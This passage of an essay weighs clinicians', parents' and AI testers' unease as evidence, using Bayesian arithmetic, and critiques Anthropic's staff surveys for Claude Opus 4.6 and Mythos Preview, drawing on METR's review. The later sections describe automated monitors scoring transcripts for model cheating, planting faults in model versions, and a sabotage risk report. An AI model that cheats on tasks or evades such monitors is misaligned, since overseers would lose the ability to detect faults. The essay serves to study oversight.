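This doesn't necessarily refute the Belgian result. Much of what the English clinicians reported as gut feeling could be explained by ordinary signs of illness, and the strongest predictor was a crackling sound in the child's lungs. Only 3% of the children had both a recorded gut feeling and a low severity score, a combination closer to what the Belgian researchers were studying. Antibiotics may also have kept some of the children clinicians were worried about from getting worse. The study had only 78 hospital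 admissions, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

### Family doctors and cancer

Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, reviewed 12 articles and combined the four with usable counts, which covered 17,420 patients. Of the patients about whom the GP had recorded a gut feeling, 6.3% had cancer, compared with 1.7% of the others. The pooled odds of cancer were 4.24 times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). GPs had recorded no gut feeling about 249 of the 448 patients with cancer.

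The four studies' results varied more than chance would explain. Almost all the variation came from a Danish study of patients on a special pathway for vague but serious symptoms. GPs had already been worried enough to refer all of these patients, so a gut feeling could do less to distinguish between them. Without this study, the odds ratio rises to 5.43 and the other three results are close to one another.

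The studies use the term "gut feeling" broadly. Some recorded a GP's suspicion of cancer, and the symptom that most often prompted it was unexplained weight loss, which is a reason the GP can state. The pooled figure therefore covers something easier to put into words than informal unease. Feelings that are harder to put into words could be more or less accurate.

The cancer studies do suggest that experience helps. In a Dutch study that Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe, 43% of the patients whom GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred on a gut feeling were diagnosed with cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. But these percentages also depend on how common cancer is among each doctor's patients, and older GPs may have older patients. Given this and the Belgian result, it is unclear how much seniority improves a gut feeling.

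GPs also feel alarmed fairly often. They reported a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations in a Spanish study of 155 GPs and 1,487 patients, *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*. At two months, this sense of alarm had a sensitivity of 59% for cancer and other serious diseases combined.

### Nurses' worry on hospital wards

Many hospitals let a nurse call for urgent help because of worry alone, although Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, note that it is not always clear what worry means. The early evidence for relying on worry was weak. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that nurses often described being worried before a patient's vital signs changed. But the studies were retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember being more worried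 than she was. Accounts of what OpenAI's testers felt in April 2025 are open to the same doubt.

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by having nurses write their worry down in advance. Nurses on four wards of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again whenever their view changed. A score of 2 or above meant the nurse thought the patient was getting worse. The study covered 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nursing shift).

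For transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, the likelihood ratio was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a score of 4. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the higher figure for both scores.) Such transfers were rare, so even a score of 4 corresponded to a risk of only 5.8% per patient-day, compared with 0.15% for patients overall. Reviewers who had not seen the scores confirmed 77% of the deteriorations that nurses had identified. The rate was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the others.

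This is strong evidence that nurses' worry is informative, but it doesn't show how much of the information comes from intuition. The nurses knew their patients' vital signs, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues say they cannot separate the nurses' intuition from conscious analysis. They point out that the worry score did better than most published scores based on measurements, but the results for those scores came from other patients.

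The Dutch study *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) recorded 18,727 occasions when patients' vital signs were normal, and nurses were worried on 605 of them. They called a doctor 62 times, and more than half of the calls led to an intervention that the patient needed. The nurses presumably called about the patients who worried them most, so the other 543 worries may have been less accurate.

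### Parents in emergency departments

Parents usually know little about medicine, but they know their own child well. Hospital staff in Melbourne asked parents "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking each set of vital signs. Mills, Lin and colleagues report in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (2025) that 6.9% of the children whose parents said yes at least once went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others.

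*Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, emergency doctors' appraisal of the study for Don't Forget the Bubbles, reports that parents' concern was associated with four times the odds of intensive care before adjustment, but only 1.72 times after the researchers allowed for vital signs, triage category and other factors. Among the 1,898 cases with both a worried parent and abnormal vital signs, the worry came first in 19%, typically by about seven hours. In the rest, parents voiced their worry no earlier than the abnormal signs appeared, and some may have picked it up from the staff. Staff recorded whether parents were worried at only a third of eligible visits.

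In Oulu, Finland, parents filled in a questionnaire before a doctor saw their child. In *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children*, Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues (2026) found that being moderately or very worried had a sensitivity of 91% for severe illness, but 82.5% of parents whose children were not severely ill were also moderately or very worried. When the question was whether something was seriously wrong, sensitivity fell to 49% and the false alarm rate to 27%. About a fifth of parents did not answer that question, while nearly all said how worried they were.

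Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, asked doctors and parents about 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga. The doctors predicted serious illness better than the parents did, even though the doctors answered before any test results were available and parents could answer up to 48 hours after admission, when some must have known a good deal about how ill their child was.

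| Whose feeling | Children with the serious outcome | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Flanders, when the illness seemed not to be serious (Van den Bruel and colleagues) | 6 of 3,369 | 33% | 1.3% | 25.5 |
| Doctors in Riga (Urbane and colleagues) | 46 of 162 | 50% | 16% | 3.1 |
| Parents in Melbourne (Mills and colleagues) | about 680 of 24,239 | about 48% | about 19% | about 2.6 |
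| Parents in Riga (Urbane and colleagues) | 46 of 162 | 83% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Parents in Oulu, moderately or very worried (Pöyry and colleagues) | 567 of 2,375 | 91% | 82.5% | 1.1 |

The outcomes differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the drop from 25.5 to about 1 is too large to ignore. One likely reason is that most children in the emergency department were there because someone was already worried about them. Parents who aren't worried mostly keep their children at home, and family doctors refer the children who worry them. Worry is then so common among the children who arrive that it does little to distinguish the seriously ill from the rest. Developers' impressions would lose value in a similar way if an AI company asked for them only about models somebody was already concerned about.

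### When acting on a feeling changes the outcome

Doctors act on their gut feelings. In a Norwegian study in the cancer review, they investigated 89.5% of the patients about whom they had a gut feeling and 30.6% of the others. Doctors find more cancer where they look for it, so a gut feeling can seem more accurate than it is. The Mayo Clinic nurses called a doctor or other clinician in at least 97% of the cases in which their worry score rose to 3 or 4 during a shift, and those calls may have led to some of the transfers that the scores then appeared to predict.

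Van den Bruel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since the Belgian doctors referred more of the children they had a gut feeling about. They answer that the feeling was about as informative among the children who had seemed not to be seriously ill, whom doctors had no clinical reason to refer. This answer is reasonable but relies on the same two children.

Acting on a gut feeling can also make it look less accurate, as prescribing antibiotics may have done in England. AI companies would face a severe version of this problem. If testers are uneasy and the company retrains the model before releasing it, nobody will see what the original version would have done in public, so the record will look much the same whether the testers were right or wrong. The company could learn something by continuing to test the original version, though it would be looking for a fault that its earlier tests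 had missed.

### What carries over to a model developer

AI developers cannot apply any of these likelihood ratios to their own unease, because even within medicine the ratios range from about 1 to 40, depending on whom the researchers asked, which patients they asked about and how they worded the question.

An AI company would also struggle to measure how well its own staff's unease predicts serious faults. The Belgian researchers needed 3,369 reassuring assessments to find six that were wrong, and with only six cases, the top of the confidence interval was ten times the bottom. Serious faults are presumably more common in new models than serious infections are in children with a cough, but OpenAI's five GPT-4o updates in a year could provide five outcomes at most. Adding testers doesn't solve this, because twenty people who try the same model and discuss it are still judging a single case,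 whereas the Belgian doctors judged thousands of separate children.

Outcomes are also harder to score for AI models than for patients. A panel can decide from an X-ray whether a child had pneumonia without knowing the doctor's gut feeling. People judging whether a released model had a serious fault will often have heard who warned about it, and they may disagree about what counts as serious.

In the University of Oxford's summary of the Belgian study, Van den Bruel says that serious infections have become so rare that doctors have less experience with them than they used to. Yet the doctors' gut feelings in the study were still informative. Research on other conditions, cited in the Belgian paper, suggests that gut feeling depends mainly on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the dangerous disease. Testers who have never encountered a dangerous model might therefore still notice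 when a model behaves abnormally. Knowing what is normal helps less after a change in training, which can alter a model's normal behaviour.

Parents also influenced the Belgian doctors' gut feelings. Just as a doctor may become uneasy because a mother seems uneasy, a release manager may become uneasy because a tester does. The manager's unease is then not separate evidence, and the tester is the person to question.

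A doctor's lack of unease gives little reason to rule out serious illness. The Belgian doctors felt nothing was wrong with four of the six children they had misjudged, and a child's risk fell only from 0.2% to 0.1% when the gut feeling was absent. In the Riga study, a positive feeling that an illness would pass by itself was more informative. Of the 46 children about whom doctors felt this, 44 (96%) had no serious bacterial infection, compared with 72% of all the children in the study. Likewise, a tester who says "I'm confident in this one" may be telling a manager more than a tester who just hasn't objected, though that confidence can't cover kinds of fault the tester has never met.

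## Calculating how far a report of unease should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio does not by itself give the chance that a model is faulty. A report with a ratio of 25 can leave that chance at 4% or push it above 90%, depending on how likely a fault was before anyone felt uneasy. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

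odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

### The Belgian counts

Of the Belgian children whose illness had seemed non-serious, 6 had a serious infection and 3,363 did not. The base rate (how often the problem occurs among comparable cases, before any particular warning) is therefore 0.18%, or odds of about 1 to 560.

Multiplying these odds by 25.5, the likelihood ratio of the doctors' gut feeling, gives odds of 1 to 22, or a risk of about 4.3%. This matches the raw counts: the doctors had a gut feeling about 46 children, and 2 of them were seriously ill.

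The same method works for children about whom the doctor had no such feeling. Four of the 6 ill children and 3,319 of the 3,363 others were in this group, which gives a ratio of 0.68 and a risk of 0.12%. So a gut feeling multiplied the risk by 24, while its absence cut the risk by only a third. The absence of a rare feeling is usually weak evidence, because doctors mostly lack the feeling whether the child is ill or not.

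The absence of a gut feeling is easy to overrate. Of the children about whom the doctor felt nothing was wrong, 99.88% had no serious infection, only slightly more than the 99.82% of the whole group who had none. A reviewer for The Hospitalist nevertheless suggested that the absence of a gut feeling might be the study's more useful finding.

Because the ratio is uncertain, the risk is too. With the base rate held fixed, the risk after a gut feeling is 1.4% at the bottom of the ratio's confidence interval (7.9) and 12.8% at the top (82.0). An error in the base rate matters just as much. If 2% of the children had been seriously ill, the same ratio of 25.5 would have raised the risk to 34%.

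### Unease about a model that has passed its tests

A release manager who has already seen the test results needs to know how many times more often testers are uneasy about defective models than about sound ones, counting only models that passed the tests. If testers are uneasy only because of something the tests have already measured, this ratio is 1 and their unease gives the manager no further evidence.

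In the English study of children with coughs, the odds ratio for a gut feeling fell from 2.47 to 1.11 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89) after adjustment for age, wheezing and other predictors of hospital admission. Turnbull and colleagues suspect that clinicians were using gut feeling as an unconscious marker of signs they could have assessed directly.

In Belgium the ratio hardly changed, from 22.4 among all the children to 25.5 among those who had not seemed seriously ill. But the Belgian researchers accounted only for the doctor's overall impression, while the English ones adjusted for individual signs, so some of the Belgian doctors' gut feelings may likewise have come from drowsiness or odd breathing already in the notes. Among English children with low severity scores, the closest match to the Belgian group, a gut feeling went with only 1.26 times the odds of admission, and even the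 top of the confidence interval was only 4.13. Admission for a chest infection is a milder outcome than the Belgian one, but an estimate for another setting should probably still start from a ratio much lower than 25.5.

The value of a tester's unease depends on how much the listener already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of a signal as the improvement in decisions from adding it to existing information. The paper is about people advised by an AI system, but the mathematics is the same for a manager advised by a tester.

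Amin and colleagues also examine what happens when people treat overlapping evidence as separate, which economists call correlation neglect. A physician might add a patient's blood results to an AI recommendation that already takes them into account, and so count them twice. In their model, this mistake can lead to a worse decision than the person would have made without the advice, even though the advice was informative.

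The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that 2% of models that pass a company's tests have a serious defect, so the odds of a defect are 1 to 49. Suppose also that a certain tester is uneasy about 30% of the defective models that pass and 10% of the sound ones. Because the tester is three times as likely to be uneasy about a defective model as about a sound one, unease triples the odds to 3 to 49, a chance of about 5.8%. That is nearly three times the original risk, but the model is still very probably sound.

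### When several people are uneasy

If a second tester with the same record independently feels the same unease, the odds triple again to 9 to 49, which is about a 15.5% chance of a defect. The testers are independent if one's false alarm doesn't make the other's more likely when the model is sound, and one's correct alarm doesn't make the other's more likely when it is defective.

If the second tester is only repeating the first one's unease, the ratio for the second report is 1 and the estimate stays at 5.8%. Many real cases probably fall in between. For example, someone hears that the new model is strange, tries it for an hour and agrees. They have used the model themselves, but they might not have found it strange if nobody had mentioned it. A manager can hear the same rumour from ten people when it started with one, so the manager needs to know how many of them were uneasy before they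 heard it.

Testers can also make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies the paper cites found correlations of about 0.8 among medical experts and over 0.8 among economic modellers and sports forecasters.

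Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much such a group is worth. If J experts make numerical estimates and every pair has correlation ρ, they are equivalent to this many independent experts:

n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, ten experts provide as much evidence as 1.56 independent ones, and twenty provide as much as 1.61. Adding more experts never raises this figure above 1/ρ, or 1.67.

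The formula is for numerical estimates, so it applies only roughly to yes-or-no reports of unease. In the invented example, it implies that twenty uneasy testers would raise the chance of a defect from 2% to about 11%. Treating their reports as independent would multiply the odds by 3 twenty times, making a defect almost certain.

Broomell and Budescu find that experts agree mainly because the pieces of information they rely on are correlated. Adding people who will read the same transcripts therefore helps less than finding someone who has used the model for different work. They also cite Hogarth's result that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be more useful than a more accurate one who thinks like everyone else. Disagreement doesn't guarantee independence, though, because erratic judges also correlate weakly with each other.

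Another difficulty is that worried people are more likely to come forward. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007, Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a clever salesman who makes only true statements about a box that may contain a diamond, but leaves some facts out. The buyer has to allow for what the salesman could have mentioned and didn't. Similarly, a manager who hears from two uneasy testers has to ask how many others tried the model and felt no unease.

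The testers who aren't uneasy can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the company has ten independent testers like the one above. If two are uneasy and the other eight are not, the chance of a defect is about 2.4%, hardly more than before. If the manager hears only that at least one of the ten is uneasy, the ratio is 1.5, because that would happen with about 65% of sound models. With fifty testers, the ratio is almost 1. The same problem applies to Axios's unnamed sources, because nobody knows how many of their colleagues felt otherwise.

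Some people are uneasy about nearly everything. A tester who objects to 90% of defective models and 90% of sound ones has a ratio of 1, so their objection should not move the estimate. In the English study, nurses reported a gut feeling about 27% of the children they saw and family doctors about 18%. Individual clinicians still differed after the researchers allowed for the children's symptoms. A company that knows how often each tester is uneasy can treat a rare objection differently from a weekly one, but a tester who rarely worries can still be wrong each time.

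### How likely a defect must be before a delay pays

Whether 5.8% is high enough to delay a release depends on the costs. Let p be the chance of a serious defect, C the cost of delaying a sound model for no reason, and B the net benefit of delaying a defective one. On average the delay gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. It pays if the odds p/(1 − p) are greater than C/B, which is the same as:

p > 1 / (1 + B/C)

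Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give this formula for medical treatment and credit it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. It explains why doctors sometimes treat a disease that the patient probably doesn't have. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

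In the Belgian study there were 22 false alarms for every ill child the doctor had a gut feeling about. Acting on the feeling is therefore justified if the benefit of catching one such case outweighs the harm of 22 needless actions. The true figure could be as low as 7 or as high as 71, but a second look at the child would surely be worthwhile even at 71.

| What the decision-maker knows | Chance of serious illness or defect | Acting pays if one caught case is worth more than |
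|---|---|---|
| Child seemed not to be seriously ill | 0.18% | 560 needless actions |
| Same, and the doctor had a gut feeling | 4.3% | 22 |
| Same, and the doctor had none | 0.12% | 830 |
| Invented model passed its tests | 2% | 49 needless delays |
| Same, and one tester is uneasy | 5.8% | 16 |
| Same, and two independent testers are uneasy | 15.5% | 5.4 |

All these figures assume that acting catches the problem. If a week's delay would reveal only half of serious defects, one uneasy tester justifies the delay only if catching a defect is worth about 33 needless delays instead of 16.

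Who weighs the losses also matters. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. A company bears most of the cost of a delay, while its users may bear most of the harm from a defect. If the company gives a dollar of its own losses twice the weight of a dollar of theirs, the odds of a defect must be twice as high before it delays as they would be if it weighed both equally.

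People who cannot say how much worse one error is than the other can infer it from the lowest risk at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% but not if it were lower, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a release manager who would delay at a 5% chance of a serious defect, but not at a lower one, is treating a missed defect as 19 times as bad as a needless delay. Colleagues can then debate whether 19 is reasonable.

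The threshold also determines whether a tester's unease changes the decision. If catching a defect is worth 20 needless delays, the company should delay when the probability of a defect exceeds 4.8%, and the first tester's unease is enough to change the decision. If it is worth 10, the threshold is 9.1%, and the decision changes only after the second tester also reports unease. If it is worth 100, the company should have delayed before hearing from either tester.

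*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that information improves a decision only if at least one of the things the decision-maker might learn would make a different action better. The paper illustrates this with 500 chest X-rays read by five radiologists and an AI model. The radiologists knew things that the model did not. But when the researchers assumed that treatment was worthwhile only above a probability of five in six, the radiologist's opinion usually didn't change the best action. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the best action stayed the same in 97% on average.

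This result holds for a fixed set of possible actions. A tester's unease may be too weak to justify a delay but still justify an investigation. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) allowed for testing by deriving two thresholds. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without further tests, and between the two, the doctor should test first. Pauker and Kassirer had recommended their earlier, single-threshold method partly for analysing how "soft" clinical data affect a decision.

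### Testing whether experts add anything to a formula

All of this assumes the likelihood ratio is known. A company might first want to know whether its testers' unease adds any information to its test scores. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Comparing the testers' accuracy with that of the tests is not enough, because someone can be less accurate overall and still know something the tests miss.

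The method needs a set of past cases, each with the information available to the formula, the expert's prediction and the outcome. The researcher pairs cases in which the formula has identical information, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two expert predictions. Doing this for every pair produces one artificial data set, and the researcher repeats the process, say, a thousand times.

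If the experts know nothing beyond what is in the formula, swapping their predictions between identical-looking cases should not make the predictions less accurate on average. If they know more, their real predictions will be more accurate than nearly all of the shuffled ones. The share of shuffled sets that are at least as accurate as the real one is, in effect, the p-value, the probability that the experts would have done this well by luck.

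Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The formula was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge as predictions. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

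The doctors did worse than the score by ordinary measures. They admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% of all the patients had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients with bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%.

But the doctors did know something beyond the nine facts. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Swapping the decisions in any of these pairs would have changed the number of errors. The doctors had admitted the right patient, the one with the bad outcome, in 42 of the 44, when chance alone would have given about 22. None of the artificial data sets matched that result.

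That is strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but the information may not have come from intuition. The score does not include blood thinners, which make bleeding worse, and a doctor can ask about them. The test also does not measure how much the information is worth. Shah and colleagues object that audits of this kind may send experts to cases where what they know will not change the decision.

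### Running the test at an AI company

No company has 3,617 releases to compare, but a company could use transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Suppose an automated monitor scores each transcript for signs of cheating. Testers read the same transcripts without seeing the scores and mark the ones that make them uneasy. A separate group that does not know what the testers marked then uses logs or deeper investigation to establish whether the model cheated. The company pairs transcripts that have the same monitor score and runs the swaps. Alur and colleagues explicitly allow a single algorithm's prediction, here the monitor score, to replace the nine medical facts.

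The test does not account for experts whose decisions change the outcome, as a doctor's may change a patient's. This problem does not arise with finished transcripts, because a reader's worry cannot change what the model did.

Cheating may be so rare that few pairs contain one transcript with it and one without. Even in the hospital data, where bad outcomes were common, 956 of the 1,000 pairs contributed nothing. A company can address this by adding extra transcripts in which it knows the model cheated. The additions don't bias the comparison within pairs as long as the testers can't recognise them, but they make cheating look more common than it is, so the company would have to take its base rate from another source.

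Pairing is harder if the monitor records hundreds of features, because no two transcripts will match. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group cases that no algorithm of a chosen kind can usefully tell apart, then check whether experts can. In one chest X-ray task, human judgement improved predictions for nearly 30% of patients, though the humans were no better than the algorithms on average. The method can also use written notes instead of a yes or no, which would suit a tester who can describe what seems odd but can't name the fault.

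A company could also have testers judge whole versions of a model. Developers save many versions during training, but consecutive ones are nearly identical, so a hundred of them may count as only a few independent cases. Separately trained versions, some with a planted fault, would provide better evidence but cost more.

The company could also use either kind of experiment to replace the invented ratio of 3 with a measured one. Among the transcripts or versions that passed the automated checks, it would count how often testers were uneasy about the faulty ones and how often about the sound ones, as the Belgian researchers did with children. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault in the experiment.

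### The objection that the numbers are invented

Until somebody does this, a company that writes "5.8%" in a release memo is presenting a guess as a measurement. Nothing justifies the decimal place, and a manager who wants to launch can choose a ratio of 1.2 as easily as 3.

Using ranges shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the chance of a defect before the report is between 1% and 4%, and the likelihood ratio is between 1.5 and 6, the chance afterwards is between 1.5% and 20%. A company with a 1% threshold for delay should delay, because even the lowest estimate is above that. If its threshold is 30%, the tester's unease isn't enough to justify a delay on any of these assumptions. If its threshold is 5%, the estimates fall on both sides of it, and the company has to find out more or admit that it is making a judgement call.

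Errors matter most when the estimate is close to the threshold. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues made the estimated odds wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Their method then wrongly counted an expert's opinion as changing the best action in about half the cases where it did not. A guessed ratio for a tester's unease could easily be wrong by that much.

A manager who launches despite a tester's unease is assuming that the risk is below some threshold, even if they refuse to use numbers. The arithmetic is most useful for exposing mistakes that don't depend on the exact figures, such as counting one rumour as ten reports or forgetting the testers who felt no unease. A manager who uses a ratio should write it down before learning who is uneasy, because they will be less tempted to pick one that gives the answer they want.

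## Asking staff for their impressions without biasing the answers

AI companies already use staff impressions in formal risk decisions, mostly to support the view that a model is safe enough. Twice in 2026, Anthropic concluded that a new model could not yet automate AI research to a dangerous degree, mainly because its employees did not think it could. An impression of what a model can't do is different from a sense that something is wrong with it, but a company has to collect both from the same people and can bias both in the same ways.

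### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of these levels was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that can do AI research might speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods of assessing risk could not keep up. If a model reaches this level, Anthropic has to identify the main risks from the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and explain how it has reduced those risks.

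Anthropic had built tests to show that its models fell short of this level, but Opus 4.6 did too well on them. One test was to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold, the software and tools that let a model carry out long tasks. Anthropic decided that most of its automated tests were now saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to rule out a dangerous ability. The high scores also did not prove that the model could do a researcher's job, because the tasks were much shorter and better defined than real research.

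Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It had also surveyed staff about its previous model, Opus 4.5. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time the company included people in infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that people who have used a model less also know less about it.

The main question was whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

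Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or thought less of the model's abilities after considering the question further. The company published the result as 0 out of 16.

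Anthropic was fairly open about this. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, it gave the original split and called the conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models, omits the five initial answers from its summary of the survey. It states only that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and it rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

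Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but thought the evidence flimsy. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, he pointed out that only 11 of the 16 people surveyed had initially given a reassuring answer, and that groupthink and professional or social pressure could have affected the survey.

### METR's criticisms

METR examined the survey more closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the list of questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The review rated each problem as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem adds real uncertainty without overturning the main conclusion.

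METR rated the answer options as a significant problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The published result would have been the same if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

Another problem was that staff might not be able to judge such things at all. METR's trial with software developers had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that people could say how much a model they had barely used would improve with better tools. Anthropic's respondents gave estimates of their own productivity gain from the model that ranged from 30% to 700%, though some of that variation may reflect real differences between their jobs.

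METR considered the framing a minor problem. The survey's title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the next level of safeguards, and staff read in the introduction that the survey was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR did not object to telling people what a survey is for, but thought this wording could have nudged staff towards underrating the model.

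It also rated the sample size a minor problem. Sixteen people is very few. Even if they had been a random sample of the technical staff and had all answered "unlikely" from the start, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

METR also considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries. But it found that one of the five had never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that one person had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct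 the report, so it left this criticism out of its updated review.

The follow-up arguably deserved a harsher rating. Anthropic had good reason to question people whose answers were inconsistent, but because it contacted only the five, the count could fall but not rise. The entire drop from 31% of respondents to none came from this step. If five people had misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have too, for example by judging the model with the tools it already had. An even-handed check would also have looked for inconsistencies among the eleven, such as someone reporting a huge productivity gain but answering "unlikely".

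The survey asked about full automation, so it would have left a gap even if it had been run perfectly. METR pointed out that AI progress could accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research. It also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before other fields, such as biology.

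METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and stating what access each person had to the model and for how long. Outside the survey, it suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient the company's algorithms are and how much it spends on AI research.

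Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic did not have those months of public use to go on when it released the model, so its conclusion holding up is little evidence that the survey was good. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, though the review was published without redactions. METR wants to limit such rights in future.

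### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

By April 2026, Anthropic had replaced the entry-level threshold with a higher one, which required a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports another staff survey, of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding.

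Anthropic did no follow-up this time. It suspected that clarifying conversations would have lowered the numbers, as they had with Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 round is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic spoke only to people whose answers could go down.

Five of the 18 respondents (28%) thought Mythos Preview had at least an even chance of replacing a researcher within three months, compared with an initial 31% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6 on many tests, yet staff were no more likely to think it could replace a colleague. The samples are tiny and the groups may have differed, but a survey that gives similar results for two such different models is probably not very sensitive.

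The decision rested mainly on a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, rather than on the survey. The officer had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic said its staff had been using Mythos Preview heavily and that it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. The company called the decision informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". It therefore depended partly on one executive's tacit knowledge. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic described users' reports of a model's strengths and weaknesses as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

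Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to show what the judgement was based on. In one, an employee asked for a technical tutorial, caught four factual errors in it, and kept finding mistakes after twice asking the model to check its facts. The examples are useful because outsiders can judge them for themselves. But the company found them by searching internal reports of problems, so they show how the model fails but not how often it succeeds at similar work.

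The system cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had a section on the staff survey. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, list no such section in their contents. Their sections on AI research cover the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of how much it speeds up research, the trend in capabilities, and external testing. Staff impressions probably still influence the list of shortcomings, but they now appear alongside more measurements. In both cards, Anthropic judged the model well below its human researchers and reported that METR's tests were consistent with this.

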